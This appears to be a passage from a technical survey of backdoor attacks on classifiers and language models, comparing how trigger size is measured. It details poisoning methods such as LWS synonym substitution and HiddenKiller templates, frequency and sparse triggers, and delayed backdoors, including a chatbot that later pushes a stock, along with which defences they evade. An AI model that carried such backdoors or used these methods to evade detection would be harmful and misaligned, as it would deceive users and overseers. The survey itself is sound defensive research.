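An attacker can also reword a text instead of adding to it. The review "The plot is slow and the jokes fall flat" could become "The story is slow and the gags fall flat" or "While the plot is slow, the jokes fall flat". Readers would still find both versions unfavourable. Neither contains a strange string such as "cf", so the classifier has to recognise a pattern in the choice or order of ordinary words.

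### Synonyms

Tao and colleagues include two attacks, BadNL and LWS, that replace words with synonyms. In their example, "There is a fabric of complex ideas" becomes "There ranks a linen of complex ideas", so the trigger size is two words.

The synonym variant of BadNL seems to be a later addition. *Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021) lists only inserted words, flipped characters and changed verb tenses as the triggers in the 2020 BadNL preprint. Tao and colleagues cite the 2021 conference version, whose title includes "semantic-preserving improvements".

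LWS, which Qi and colleagues introduced, stands for "learnable combination of word substitution". They first tried a fixed rule that replaces each word with its rarest substitute, but this had an ASR of only 54% to 68% on BERT. LWS instead trains a second network, the trigger inserter, to choose the substitutes:

1. For each word in a text, find up to five substitutes with the same part of speech. HowNet, a database that breaks down the meanings of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words into basic units, supplies them. Words with the same units count as substitutes.
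2. Give every candidate at position j a probability proportional to exp((s − w) · q), where w is the embedding of the original word, s is the embedding of the candidate, and q is a vector that the trigger inserter learns for that position.
3. Draw one word at random from these probabilities, and repeat for every position.
4. Train the trigger inserter and the classifier together, so that the rewritten texts end up in the target class and the clean ones keep their correct labels.

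The original word is also a candidate, and its score is always exp(0) = 1 because s − w is zero. If the products for two substitutes are 2 and −1, their scores are 7.39 and 0.37. The probabilities are then 84% for the first substitute, 4% for the second and 11% for keeping the original word.

Randomly drawing a word gives the trigger inserter no gradient to learn from, because a tiny change in q usually leaves the chosen word the same. During training, Qi and colleagues therefore feed the classifier a weighted average of the candidates' embeddings, which changes smoothly with q.

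They poisoned 10% of the training texts in three datasets: SST-2 (film review sentences), OLID (offensive and inoffensive posts) and AG's News (news articles on four topics).

| Dataset | Accuracy of a clean model | Clean accuracy with LWS | ASR of LWS | ASR of the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.3% | 88.6% | 97.2% | 55.2% |
| OLID | 82.9% | 82.9% | 97.1% | 68.4% |
| AG's News | 93.1% | 92.0% | 99.6% | 53.9% |

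The ASR of LWS rose with the number of words it replaced. Replacing a few words gave an ASR above 75%, but the ASR came close to 100% only when LWS replaced many. Short texts, and texts in which many words have no substitutes, are therefore harder to attack.

To test stealth, Qi and colleagues mixed 50 poisoned OLID posts with 150 genuine ones and asked three people to judge which ones a machine had altered. In the LWS test, the annotators flagged 19 of the poisoned posts (38%) and 18 of the genuine ones (12%) by majority vote. When the trigger was a set of inserted words such as "tq", they caught 46 of the 50 poisoned posts. The LWS substitutions were therefore hard to spot, but they still made posts look more suspicious than genuine ones.

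Automatic checks did worse. ONION, the perplexity-based defence, lowered the ASR of LWS by less than five points on each of the three datasets. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) tested a defence that looks for words with an unusually strong influence on the prediction. The defence lowered the 92.25% ASR on SST-2 by only 2.69 points, perhaps because synonyms fit their context well.

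Some of the substitutes were not synonyms. LWS replaced "year" with "week" and "years" with "weeks", presumably because both words name units of time, and replaced "stock options" with "load keys". When Qi and colleagues took the substitutes from WordNet, which lists synonyms directly, the ASR on SST-2 fell to 92.1%, and to 76.6% with ONION applied. They attribute HowNet's advantage to its larger supply of candidates. The choice of dictionary made little difference on the other two datasets, so an attacker can often use WordNet without lowering the ASR much.

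### The row for synonym attacks

BadNL and LWS fit the token/word row better than the syntactic row, because the size of a synonym trigger is a number of words. Tao and colleagues put them in the token/word row in their list of example sentences, but in the syntactic row in their table. The syntactic row would also give absurd sizes. Suppose that h reduced each sentence to its grammatical structure, such as "article, noun, verb, adjective". LWS only replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, so in principle every LWS trigger would have size zero, as would a change from "The plot is slow" to "The plot is superb".

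Moving both attacks to the token/word row leaves the syntactic L0 cell empty. It also groups them with attacks that insert words and sentences, which a detector would find quite differently.

LWS preserves the meaning of a sentence by restricting each word to a short list of substitutes. Even in the right row, the count of replaced words doesn't measure this limit. Replacing "slow" with "superb" changes the meaning but counts as one replacement, while a thorough LWS rewrite might count as ten. A weighted edit distance could represent the limit by giving a small weight to replacing a word with a near-synonym and a large weight to replacing it with an unrelated word. It would still be a metric as long as the weights for single-word changes, including insertions and deletions, obeyed the three rules.

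### Sentence templates

HiddenKiller (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) poisons a classifier with paraphrases that all have the same grammatical structure, which serves as the trigger.

A parser turns a sentence into a tree by dividing it into phrases, then smaller phrases, and finally words. HiddenKiller uses only the top two layers of this tree, which Qi and colleagues call a template. The template of "I like apples." is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop.

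The attacker parses the training set and counts how often each of 20 templates occurs. In all three datasets, the rarest template was a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The attacker then rewrites some training sentences to fit the rarest template, using SCPN, a network that paraphrases a sentence to match a given template. For example, SCPN changes "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The attacker discards paraphrases with repeated words or very high perplexity, and gives the remaining ones the target label.

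Qi and colleagues used the same three datasets as the LWS experiments and poisoned 20% of the training texts. The ASR on BERT was 98.2% for SST-2, 99.2% for OLID and 99.9% for AG's News, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. When the attacker poisoned 30% and the victim then fine-tuned the model on clean data, the ASR was 91.5%, 99.0% and 99.5%. The LSTM, an older type of network, was somewhat less vulnerable. They suggest that LSTMs learn syntax less well, since a classifier built on the LSTM's internal features could tell paraphrases from original sentences 78% of the time, compared with 97% for BERT.

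They also compared six templates on SST-2. The attack worked best with the rarest template, with an ASR of 96.9% and clean accuracy of 90.4%. The most common template, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, already occurred in 32% of the clean training sentences, but the attack still reached an ASR of 88.9% with it, with clean accuracy of 86.6%.

This last result is hard to explain if the model responded only to the template, because it would then have classified nearly all ordinary sentences with that template as favourable. If about half of these sentences are unfavourable, clean accuracy should have been about 16 points lower, but it was less than four points below the figure for the rarest template. The model must have distinguished SCPN's paraphrases from ordinary sentences with the same structure, probably by other traces of SCPN's writing. The toxicity detector had similarly learned to recognise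 machine-written endings.

The template still matters. Qi and colleagues took a model trained on the rare template and used SCPN to rewrite the triggered inputs in the common template. The ASR fell from 98.2% to 62.0%, even though SCPN had also generated the new sentences.

A rare template makes the backdoor easier to learn, but it is conspicuous across the dataset. One such template appeared in 0.01% of the clean SST-2 training set, or about one of its 6,920 sentences. Poisoning 20% of the set would raise that to nearly 1,400, all with the same label. Someone reading them one at a time might not notice anything suspicious, but a defender who counted templates would find them at once.

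Other attackers have used smaller grammatical changes. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) describes one attack that swaps two words in a sentence and another that changes active sentences to passive or the reverse. The second attack can also change the tense to a form with "will have been", so "the jokes fall flat" might become "the jokes will have been falling flat". Hardly any reviewer would write this form by accident, but it also sounds odd. Swapping two words is a small change by edit distance, whereas changing the voice can rearrange most of a sentence, so these attacks don't all belong in the same row as HiddenKiller.

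### Writing styles

Style transfer attacks rewrite text in a chosen style, such as old-fashioned English, and train the classifier to associate that style with the target class. Tao and colleagues include two such attacks, StyleAttack (Fanchao Qi and colleagues, 2021) and LISM (Pan and colleagues, 2022). In Tao and colleagues' example, a sentence about complex ideas and deep feelings ends with "the depths of the feelings thereof are deep".

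Tao and colleagues describe both these attacks and HiddenKiller with one formula:

g(x) = Decoder(Encoder(x, q))

Here q is a grammatical template or a style. The attacker chooses q, and a ready-made network rewrites the text to match it. The formula resembles the one for photo filters, but with those the attacker searches for the weights of a layer between the encoder and decoder.

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by what the attacker must control. For StyleAttack and HiddenKiller, the attacker only has to publish a poisoned dataset, and any model trained on it may acquire the backdoor. For LWS, the attacker must control the training, because the trigger inserter learns from the classifier's gradients. Cui and colleagues write that textual attacks in general, including style-based ones, have achieved an ASR of nearly 100%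 with little loss of clean accuracy.

A rewritten text can lose part of its meaning. In an example from Tao and colleagues, the original sentence mentions "feelings that profoundly deepen" the ideas, but the HiddenKiller version is only "When they do, there is a substance of complex ideas", which omits the feelings and leaves "they" with nothing to refer to. SCPN dates from 2018, and a current language model could probably paraphrase better, but an attacker would still have to check that the paraphrase kept the meaning.

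Such losses can inflate the ASR. If a paraphrase turns a clearly unfavourable review into a vague one, a clean model may also call it favourable. Cui and colleagues also say that a prediction can change because of the trigger or because of a shift in meaning. Testing the same paraphrases on a clean model would help separate these two causes.

### Perplexity and grammatical errors

Perplexity and the number of grammatical errors, which Tao and colleagues suggest for paraphrases, each score a single sentence, but one can turn such a score into a distance. If h(x) is the perplexity of x, the size of a trigger is

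|h(g(x)) − h(x)|

This distance satisfies all three rules but doesn't account for meaning. If a language model gives "dull" and "superb" the same probability after "The film is", the two sentences have the same perplexity, so the distance between them is zero. Counting grammatical errors has the same problem, since both sentences have none.

These scores might still indicate whether people notice a trigger. For HiddenKiller, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned SST-2 sentences with 160 genuine ones and again asked three people which a machine had altered. They report accuracy as F1 scores, which combine missed triggers and false alarms. The table's counts of caught triggers are calculated from those scores.

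| Trigger | Triggers caught | Average perplexity | Average grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 224.4 | 3.51 |
| Inserted rare words | 29 of 40 | 302.3 | 5.26 |
| Inserted sentence | about 38 of 40 | 249.2 | 3.99 |
| Template | about 2 of 40 | 186.7 | 3.94 |

The annotators found inserted sentences more easily than rare words, but both automatic scores give the opposite order. This may be because every poisoned text in the inserted-sentence group contained the same sentence about watching a film.

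Treating perplexity as a distance also gives a strange result. The paraphrases had an average perplexity about 38 lower than that of genuine reviews, while the average for inserted sentences differed from the genuine one by only 25. The paraphrase therefore counts as the larger trigger, although people missed nearly all the paraphrases and caught nearly all the inserted sentences. Counting only increases in perplexity would avoid this, but the measure would then no longer be a distance, which must be the same in both directions.

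Cui and colleagues measured the average changes on SST-2 for the same three kinds of trigger and for StyleAttack. They also scored how similar each triggered text was to the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning.

| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammatical errors | Similarity to the original |
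|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare words | +413.3 | +0.74 | 93.0 |
| Inserted sentence | −142.0 | +0.04 | 83.8 |
| Template | −167.3 | +0.71 | 66.5 |
| Style | +227.7 | −2.61 | 59.4 |

Inserting a sentence lowered perplexity here but raised it in the HiddenKiller experiment, so even the direction of the change depends on the setup. The number of grammatical errors is no more reliable as a measure. A template adds almost as many errors as a nonsense word, while StyleAttack removes more than two per text, perhaps because the rewriting network also corrects the review's grammar. If distance were the absolute change in the number of errors, StyleAttack would have the largest trigger of the four, even though it reduces errors.

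### Closeness in meaning

A more basic problem with placing HiddenKiller in the syntactic row is that the attacker deliberately picks a template that is rare in the training set, so most of these triggers would be large under a good syntactic distance. The attacker changes the syntax while trying to preserve the meaning. Tao and colleagues come close to making this distinction in their list of examples, which gives the regulation space of style transfer as "syntactic/semantic".

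A sentence encoder could supply a semantic space, with h(x) as the embedding of the whole text. Similarity scores of this kind are usually cosines, which depend on the angle between two embeddings. Subtracting the cosine from 1 doesn't give a valid distance. For three embeddings at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the two short steps are 0.29 each, but the direct route is 1.00, so a detour makes the trip shorter. If one first scales every embedding to length 1, the Euclidean distance between them is valid and equals

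√(2 − 2 × cosine)

If Cui and colleagues' scores are cosines multiplied by 100, their averages correspond to distances of roughly 0.37 for rare words, 0.57 for the inserted sentence, 0.82 for the template and 0.90 for the style.

Ranking the triggers by how hard they are for people to notice would almost reverse this order, at least for the three that the annotators judged. This is acceptable because the condition on human perception allows noticeable triggers as long as the class stays the same, and a careless paraphrase is more likely to change the class than an inserted "cf". Cui and colleagues accordingly use perplexity and grammar to measure stealth, and similarity to measure whether the text keeps its meaning.

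Embedding distance is therefore the best of these candidates for paraphrase attacks, but the limit β would have to be very loose. Two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart, so a limit of 0.90 would allow many changes of meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its opinion but may move its embedding by less than 0.90, because the subject and nearly all the words stay the same. Encoders can also place texts with the same meaning far apart, as Sentence-BERT did with invisible characters.

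For a classifier, the most direct test would be to ask people to classify each paraphrase. In both human tests described above, the annotators instead judged whether a machine had altered the text, so a paraphrase that turned a bad review into a fluent good one would have passed. People can't judge every candidate in a search, but the search could use embedding distance to reject the worst ones, and people could judge a sample of the rest.

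### Topics, languages and registers

Models that write text can respond to features of a request that are even more general than a template. An attacker could in principle train a chatbot to give harmful answers only when a question is about a certain topic, in a certain language or at a certain level of formality. The composite attack on the news classifier already used a trigger of this kind, a move from sport to world news within one text.

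Register fits Tao and colleagues' scheme much as style does. Rewriting a question in a formal register keeps its meaning, so the change should be small in a semantic space. Translation also keeps the meaning, but it changes nearly every word. Measuring that change in a semantic space would require an encoder that gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning in different languages.

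Changing the topic of a question, however, usually changes the question itself. If g turned a request for gardening advice into a request for legal advice, people would expect a different answer, so the condition on human perception would fail. For a classifier, whether the condition fails depends on the task. A sentiment classifier, for example, should give the same label to a bad review of a comedy and a bad review of a horror film, although the two texts may be far apart in any semantic space.

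With a topic trigger, the attacker also doesn't have to alter the input, since some users will raise the topic themselves. Ordinary test texts on that topic will activate the backdoor too and count as errors, which could expose it. But if only 1% of the test texts concern the topic, getting all of them wrong lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is less than LWS lowered it on SST-2.

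## Attacks the first table leaves out, and other ways to sort them

The image half of the table has only two rows, pixels and features, but a picture can be described in many other ways. Tao and colleagues tried one of these, frequency space. They guessed that clean models would also have backdoors there, although none of the attacks they had collected measured its trigger in that space.

### Pictures as sums of waves

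The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) describes a picture as a sum of waves. For one colour of a picture with M rows and N columns, it computes

h(u, v) = Σ x(r, c) × exp(−2πi × (ru/M + cv/N))

The sum runs over all pixels, x(r, c) is the value of the pixel in row r and column c, and i is the square root of −1. The result is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave with u cycles down the picture and v cycles across it, and whose angle gives the wave's position. There are as many values as pixels, and the inverse transform recovers the picture from them exactly. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, such as a pale sky above dark ground, while high frequencies describe fine detail and sharp edges.

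Tao and colleagues then used the stamping formula on the waves instead of the pixels:

g(x) = DFT⁻¹((1 − m) × DFT(x) + m × δ)

With an L1 limit of 0.05, they found triggers of this form in 20 clean models, with an average ASR of 89.40% on inputs of all classes. The triggers mainly changed high frequencies and looked like raindrops or ripples in the image.

Tao and colleagues leave out the details of the limit for lack of space, but 0.05 can't be the plain sum of the changes. The inverse transform divides by the number of pixels, so a total change of 0.05 in the frequencies of a 32-by-32 picture could change any pixel by at most 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005, far less than the smallest step on the usual 256-step colour scale, which is about 0.004. The limit is therefore probably an average, either of the changes or of the mask. If it is the average change per frequency, no pixel can change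 by more than 0.05, and every trigger it allows would also fit easily within the limits of Class III.

### Which distances make frequency a new space

Let d be the change in the pixels and D the resulting change in the frequencies. Parseval's theorem states that

‖D‖₂ = √(MN) × ‖d‖₂

The transform works like a rotation followed by a change of scale, and rotation doesn't change lengths. For a 224-by-224 picture, √(MN) is 224, so every trigger is exactly 224 times as large in frequency L2 as in pixel L2. A limit of 224 × β on the frequencies therefore allows the same triggers as a limit of β on the pixels, and a cell for frequency L2 would duplicate Class II.

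*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) makes use of this. The attack is meant to be stealthy in both spaces, but it penalises only the L2 change in frequency, because the distance is the same in the pixels. (It uses the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the DFT that needs no complex numbers and can be scaled so that the constant is 1.)

The other distances do change. The four-pixel patch and blend from the beginning changed the pixels by (0, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0.16, −0.10, 0.10, −0.16). The DFTs of these changes have magnitudes of (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) and (0, 0.08, 0.52, 0.08).

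| Distance | Patch, pixels | Blend, pixels | Patch, frequencies | Blend, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| L1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| L2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| L-infinity | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Both L2 sizes double, so the patch stays about 1.9 times as large as the blend. By every other distance, the trigger that is smaller in pixels is larger in frequencies. L1 was thus a good choice for a new class, because it is small for triggers that concentrate on a few waves and large for triggers that involve many.

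Changing a single pixel alters every frequency by the same amount. SIG adds a single wave, whose stripes change nearly every pixel but only two of the 50,176 frequency values in each colour of a 224-by-224 picture, as long as no pixel has to be clipped to stay within the valid range. Two values change because the DFT of a real-valued picture stores each wave as a pair. SIG is in Class III because its stripes are faint, but it would fit at least as well in a cell for frequency L0.

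Other attackers have chosen frequencies deliberately. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reports that many existing triggers leave severe high-frequency artefacts that natural pictures lack, and proposes triggers without them. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes an attack that sets selected frequencies to chosen strengths. It relies on people hardly noticing the change if each frequency stays within a threshold, which amounts to an L-infinity limit on frequencies. The attack in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) alters the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. FTrojan and WaveAttack also belong to this family.

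The evolutionary attack changes a fixed number of frequency bands, so it limits L0 as well as penalising L2. A frequency row would therefore have attacks in at least three columns, and only the L2 column would duplicate an existing class.

### Few pixels, each changed a little

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, wanted a trigger that changes as few pixels as a patch but is as hard to see as faint noise. Their attack, SIBA, adds a fixed trigger t to every picture, with two limits:

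‖t‖₀ ≤ k and ‖t‖∞ ≤ ε

Cutting most of the pixels out of an existing faint trigger at random often failed, especially on larger pictures. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the position of the remaining pixels, which matters more when the trigger is small and weak. SIBA therefore chooses the positions and the values together:

1. Start with an empty trigger and a clean model trained beforehand.
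2. Every few rounds, find the k entries where a change would most affect the model's loss on the target class.
3. Move the trigger a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, and cut any value beyond ε back to ε.
4. Set all entries outside the chosen k to zero, and repeat.

The attacker then poisons a small part of the training data with the finished trigger. Testing each candidate trigger on a model trained with it would require a full training run every time, so the attacker tests candidates on the clean model instead. Steps 1 to 4 therefore search for an inherent backdoor in the clean model, and the poisoning strengthens what they find. This may be why the triggers contained recognisable traces of the target class.

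SIBA fits in both Class I and Class III, since its triggers respect both limits. Its triggers are also small in L2, because k changes of at most ε have a length of at most ε × √k. If k were 1% of the 150,528 entries in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and ε were 0.05, L2 would be at most about 1.9, compared with about 17 for the hidden string. A table with one column per attack has no natural place for SIBA, but the classes can overlap. A search that covered all of either class would include SIBA's triggers.

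*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) applies the same pair of limits to a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. When the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise, the model produces a picture the attacker chose. TooBad first searches for a trigger that already steers the clean model towards this picture, then poisons the training data with it. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was above 85% on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks typically needed to poison 10%. With 5% poisoned, the ASR was close to 100% after three to five passes through the data.

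Tao and colleagues intended the two distances to stand in for human perception. Both are easy to compute for noise, but they no longer serve that purpose, because people can't assign random noise to a class and so have no judgement that the trigger could change. Truong and Le limit the trigger so that the noise still looks random to a defence.

### The empty cell for a few features

An encoder's structure makes it hard to change only a few features, which is what an attack in the feature-space L0 cell must do. A 3-by-3 kernel covers each inner pixel from nine positions, so a first layer with 64 such kernels computes 576 features that depend on that pixel. Later layers spread the change further. Most of these changes may be tiny, but L0 counts every one. Ignoring changes below some threshold would help, but the resulting measure would break the rule that only identical points are at distance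 zero.

An attacker can change two frequencies, leave the rest alone and transform the result back into a picture, even though each frequency depends on every pixel. But an ordinary encoder has no exact inverse, so decoding its features and encoding the result again changes nearly all of them slightly. With an exactly invertible encoder, an attacker could edit five features and keep the others fixed, provided that the new pixel values stayed within the valid range.

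### Keeping a whole collection similar

A different kind of limit applies to many pictures at once. *Check Your Other Door!* mentions an attack that minimises the Wasserstein distance between the internal representations of clean and triggered pictures. The attack appears to be the Wasserstein Backdoor, which Khoa Doan, Yingjie Lao and Ping Li published in 2021.

The Wasserstein distance between two collections of points is the smallest average distance the points of one must move to turn it into the other. Suppose a feature is 0 for half the clean pictures and 1 for the other half, and the trigger swaps the two values. The feature changes by 1 in every picture, but the collection still contains equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the Wasserstein distance between the clean and triggered collections is zero.

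Tao and colleagues' definition measures the distance between a clean picture and its own triggered version. If these distances are small on average, the Wasserstein distance must also be small, because moving each picture to its own triggered version is one way to turn the clean collection into the triggered one. The example shows that the reverse doesn't hold. A Wasserstein limit can hide an attack from a defender who looks for unusual clusters of features, but it doesn't guarantee that people still recognise any particular picture. Including it would therefore require changing the definition as well as adding a column.

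### UNICORN and the place of WaNet

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, sort attacks by the space in which the attacker inserts the trigger. Two of the four authors had also worked on the preprint with the original table. They write every trigger as

g(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) × φ(x) + m × t)

Here φ is an invertible map from pixels to another space, m is a mask in that space, and t is the content that replaces part of the original. The formula describes ordinary stamping when φ is the identity and frequency triggers when φ is the DFT.

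Wang and colleagues distinguish four spaces: pixel, signal (for Instagram filters), feature (for WaNet) and numerical. Their example of a numerical attack is BppAttack, which stores colours less precisely. For example, a colour value of 181 is 10110101 in binary, and replacing the last three digits with zeros gives 10110000, or 176. In this simplified version, φ converts the value to binary and the mask selects the last three digits. No value changes by more than 7 out of 255, or 0.027, so the simplified attack would probably fall in Class III under Tao and colleagues' rules. The real attack also uses dithering, which adds a fine pattern to disguise the missing shades.

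To recover an unknown trigger from a backdoored model, UNICORN also has to find φ. It trains one neural network to act as φ and another as its inverse, while searching for m and t. The mask may cover at most about 10% of the new space, and the triggered picture must have an SSIM of more than 0.85 with the original. UNICORN therefore searches for something close to the missing feature-space L0 attack, but in a space it learns for each model.

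A small part of the model's internal activations, 10% by default, must also be enough to produce the target class even when the rest come from other pictures. This condition helps distinguish the planted trigger from other changes that happen to mislead the model.

Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on eight attacks and nine network designs, with ten clean pictures per class. The triggers it recovered had an average ASR of 95.60%. The table compares them with those Neural Cleanse recovered from one design trained on CIFAR-10.

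| Attack | Space in UNICORN | Tao and colleagues' class | ASR, Neural Cleanse | ASR, UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pixel | I | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blend | Pixel | III | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| SIG | Pixel | III | 89.69% | 99.17% |
| Three filters | Signal | IV | 63.63–73.93% | 94.57–97.50% |
| WaNet | Feature | II | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | Numerical | – | 55.83% | 99.33% |

In a detection test with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each group of attacks, UNICORN detected 19 of the models with pixel attacks, all 20 with filters and 18 with WaNet. Neural Cleanse detected 19, 2 and 8, respectively. Each method wrongly flagged one clean model.

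These results are good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for the four spaces. When Wang and colleagues removed the condition on activations, the average ASR on another network design fell from 94.25% to 64.56%, even though UNICORN could still learn any φ. The search also doesn't specify which of the four spaces to use, so it could succeed without finding the space named in the table.

WaNet also fits the formula less well than a patch does. If the mask is either 0 or 1 everywhere, stamping a picture twice has the same effect as stamping it once, whatever φ is, because the second stamp replaces t with t. Warping a picture twice bends it further, so no invertible φ can represent the warp exactly with such a mask. This argument doesn't apply to masks with intermediate values. An approximation was evidently enough to activate the backdoor.

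Tao and colleagues file WaNet under pixel L2, whereas Wang and colleagues file it under feature space. These labels are compatible because Wang and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker applies the trigger, while Tao and colleagues sort them by where the resulting change is measured. In their search, Tao and colleagues model WaNet as a change to an encoder's features and then measure it in pixels, so they also treat it as a feature-space change in Wang and colleagues' sense. They do the reverse with filters, applying them directly to the pixels and measuring the change in features.

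Someone searching for a trigger needs to know where the change is applied, which determines what the search can try, and where it is measured, which determines what the search should reject. UNICORN learns where to apply the change and uses the same two limits for every attack. It can therefore look for attacks that nobody has classified, but its SSIM limit of 0.85 could exclude a strong filter even if people could still easily recognize the image.

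### Other questions about an attack

Surveys usually sort attacks by several properties at once, so an attack can appear under several headings. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses five properties: the stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor, the type of trigger, whether the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, how the model represents the backdoor, and the task.

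Most of these properties are independent of the trigger's size. SIG's stripes, for example, are equally large with correct and incorrect labels.

The stages are less clear-cut. Abbasi and colleagues discuss the input-aware attack both as data poisoning and as an attack at inference time, when the finished model is in use. The attack's generator makes a new trigger for each picture at that stage, and an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign also adds the trigger then. In both cases, the model learned the backdoor during training. The inference-time category is therefore partly about how the attacker makes the trigger, rather than when the attacker plants the backdoor.

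Another common distinction is between static triggers, which are the same for every picture, and dynamic ones, which change from picture to picture. It divides Class I, which contains both static and dynamic patches. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines this distinction with the trigger's extent, separating static local triggers, static global ones, sets of several static triggers, and dynamic triggers.

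Their own attack, DAR, depends on a property that none of these groups describes. The attacker looks for a pattern that already occurs in many clean training pictures, such as a common arrangement of pixels in the bottom right corner, and gives those pictures the target label without altering them. Later the attacker pastes the pattern into any picture to activate the backdoor. Another version does the same with low frequencies. Both versions replace content in part of a space, much as UNICORN's formula does.

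Lee and colleagues then trained a second model to imitate the backdoored one on clean ImageNet pictures, a method called knowledge distillation that is commonly used to make smaller copies of models. The ASR of an ordinary patch fell from 99.11% to 0.11%, because no clean picture contained the patch, so the copy was never trained on the original's response to it. With DAR's corner patch, the ASR fell only from 99.95% to 96.23%. However, DAR's patch lowered the original model's clean accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary patch. Both triggers are small patches in Class I, so their L0 size does not reflect this difference.

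Attacks also differ in which inputs the trigger works on. Tao and colleagues distinguish universal from label-specific triggers. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoors Can Trivially Evade Defenses* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) adds a third kind, which works on pictures of any class, but only if the picture also contains a feature irrelevant to the task. For example, sunglasses might make a face recognition model identify somebody as the administrator only when that person is smiling. In a test with an object detector, a blue T-shirt made its wearer undetectable only in the rain.

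Ma and colleagues treat this as a type of backdoor rather than a type of trigger, and note that it can use any trigger. They mostly used a plain white square. Such a backdoor would fail the exploitability condition if the ASR were averaged over a whole class. For example, if the trigger works only on smiling faces and half of the people in the test photographs smile, the ASR is at most about 50%. Averaging over only the smiling people would solve this, but the defender would have to know that smiling matters.

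### Triggers outside the input

All these schemes assume that the attacker activates the backdoor through the input. Abbasi and colleagues describe a model that behaves normally until somebody flips one bit in the memory that stores its weights. The flip activates the backdoor by changing f rather than x. If the input stays the same, the change to x has size zero in every regulation space, and the attack looks the same in the table as no attack.

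Some attacks on the weights still belong in Class I, such as editing them by hand to plant a backdoor that responds to an ordinary patch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on IARPA's TrojAI programme, gives weight manipulations and backdoors in a network's architecture their own sections beside image and text triggers. Used as a classification, this division mixes how the attacker plants the backdoor with what activates it.

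In other cases, a single input containing the trigger isn't enough to activate the backdoor. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a language model a small module that counts how often a trigger has appeared. The model answers normally until the count reaches a threshold, after which the trigger produces the attacker's output. On four text classification datasets, clean accuracy stayed above 94% and the ASR after activation was about 99%.

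The trigger can be an everyday phrase because the module keeps the backdoor dormant at first. Ding and colleagues give the example of a financial chatbot that answers questions about a certain stock sensibly 10,000 times and then starts telling people to buy it. The attacker has to modify the model's structure because an ordinary classifier doesn't remember earlier inputs.

The definition of a backdoor treats the model as a function of x alone, but this model's output also depends on the count. The same triggered question can have an ASR of zero in a test before release and nearly 100% a few months later. Treating the whole history of questions as the input could repair the definition. The size of the trigger would then be the number of questions the attacker had to add, which could be zero if ordinary customers asked about the stock often enough.

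## Searching untampered models for each class of trigger

Tao and colleagues downloaded models that other people had trained on clean data and searched for triggers that already worked, leaving the weights unchanged. Somebody who plants a backdoor instead chooses a trigger and then trains a model to respond to it. The search needs a template for the trigger and a distance that limits its size, and each class in their table supplies both.

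### From a class to a search

For triggers that change pixels, the template is the stamping formula, with a mask and a pattern that may depend on the image. For triggers that change features, it is an encoder, a convolutional layer and a decoder. Either way, the trigger g contains adjustable numbers, θ. For a fixed patch these are the values of the mask and the pattern, and for a filter they are the weights of the convolutional layer. The search looks for the θ that minimises

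E[ L(f(g(x)), y_t) + λ × R(x) ]

The first term is the loss from the exploitability condition. R is a penalty for large changes, and λ sets its weight:

R(x) = k × (distance(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β)^b

Here k and b are constants, and b is greater than 1. With k = 1 and b = 10, for example, the penalty is 0.001 for a trigger at half the limit β, 0.35 at 90% of the limit, and 58 at 150% of the limit. The penalty therefore barely restricts small triggers but rises steeply near the limit. Because it is always finite, a search can still end slightly above the limit, so one has to measure the finished trigger.

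The optimisation works like training, except that it adjusts θ instead of the model's weights. The searcher needs those weights and some clean images. Tao and colleagues used 100 images for CIFAR-10 models, 300 for ImageNet models, and 2,000 or 5,000 for the dynamic and input-aware attacks, whose triggers vary from image to image. They then measured the ASR on the whole test set or, for a label-specific trigger, on all test images of the victim class.

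The rule limits a trigger to the size of its injected counterpart but does not set a minimum attack success rate (ASR), so the number of backdoors in a model depends on the ASR one requires.

### Making words searchable

A search for trigger words usually relies on the same device as LWS, the synonym attack: the model receives a weighted average of word embeddings instead of a single word. Here the average covers the whole vocabulary. The searcher gives every word i a score s_i and turns the scores into probabilities, which serve as the weights:

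p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

Gradient descent adjusts the scores. At the end, the searcher replaces the average with the most probable word.

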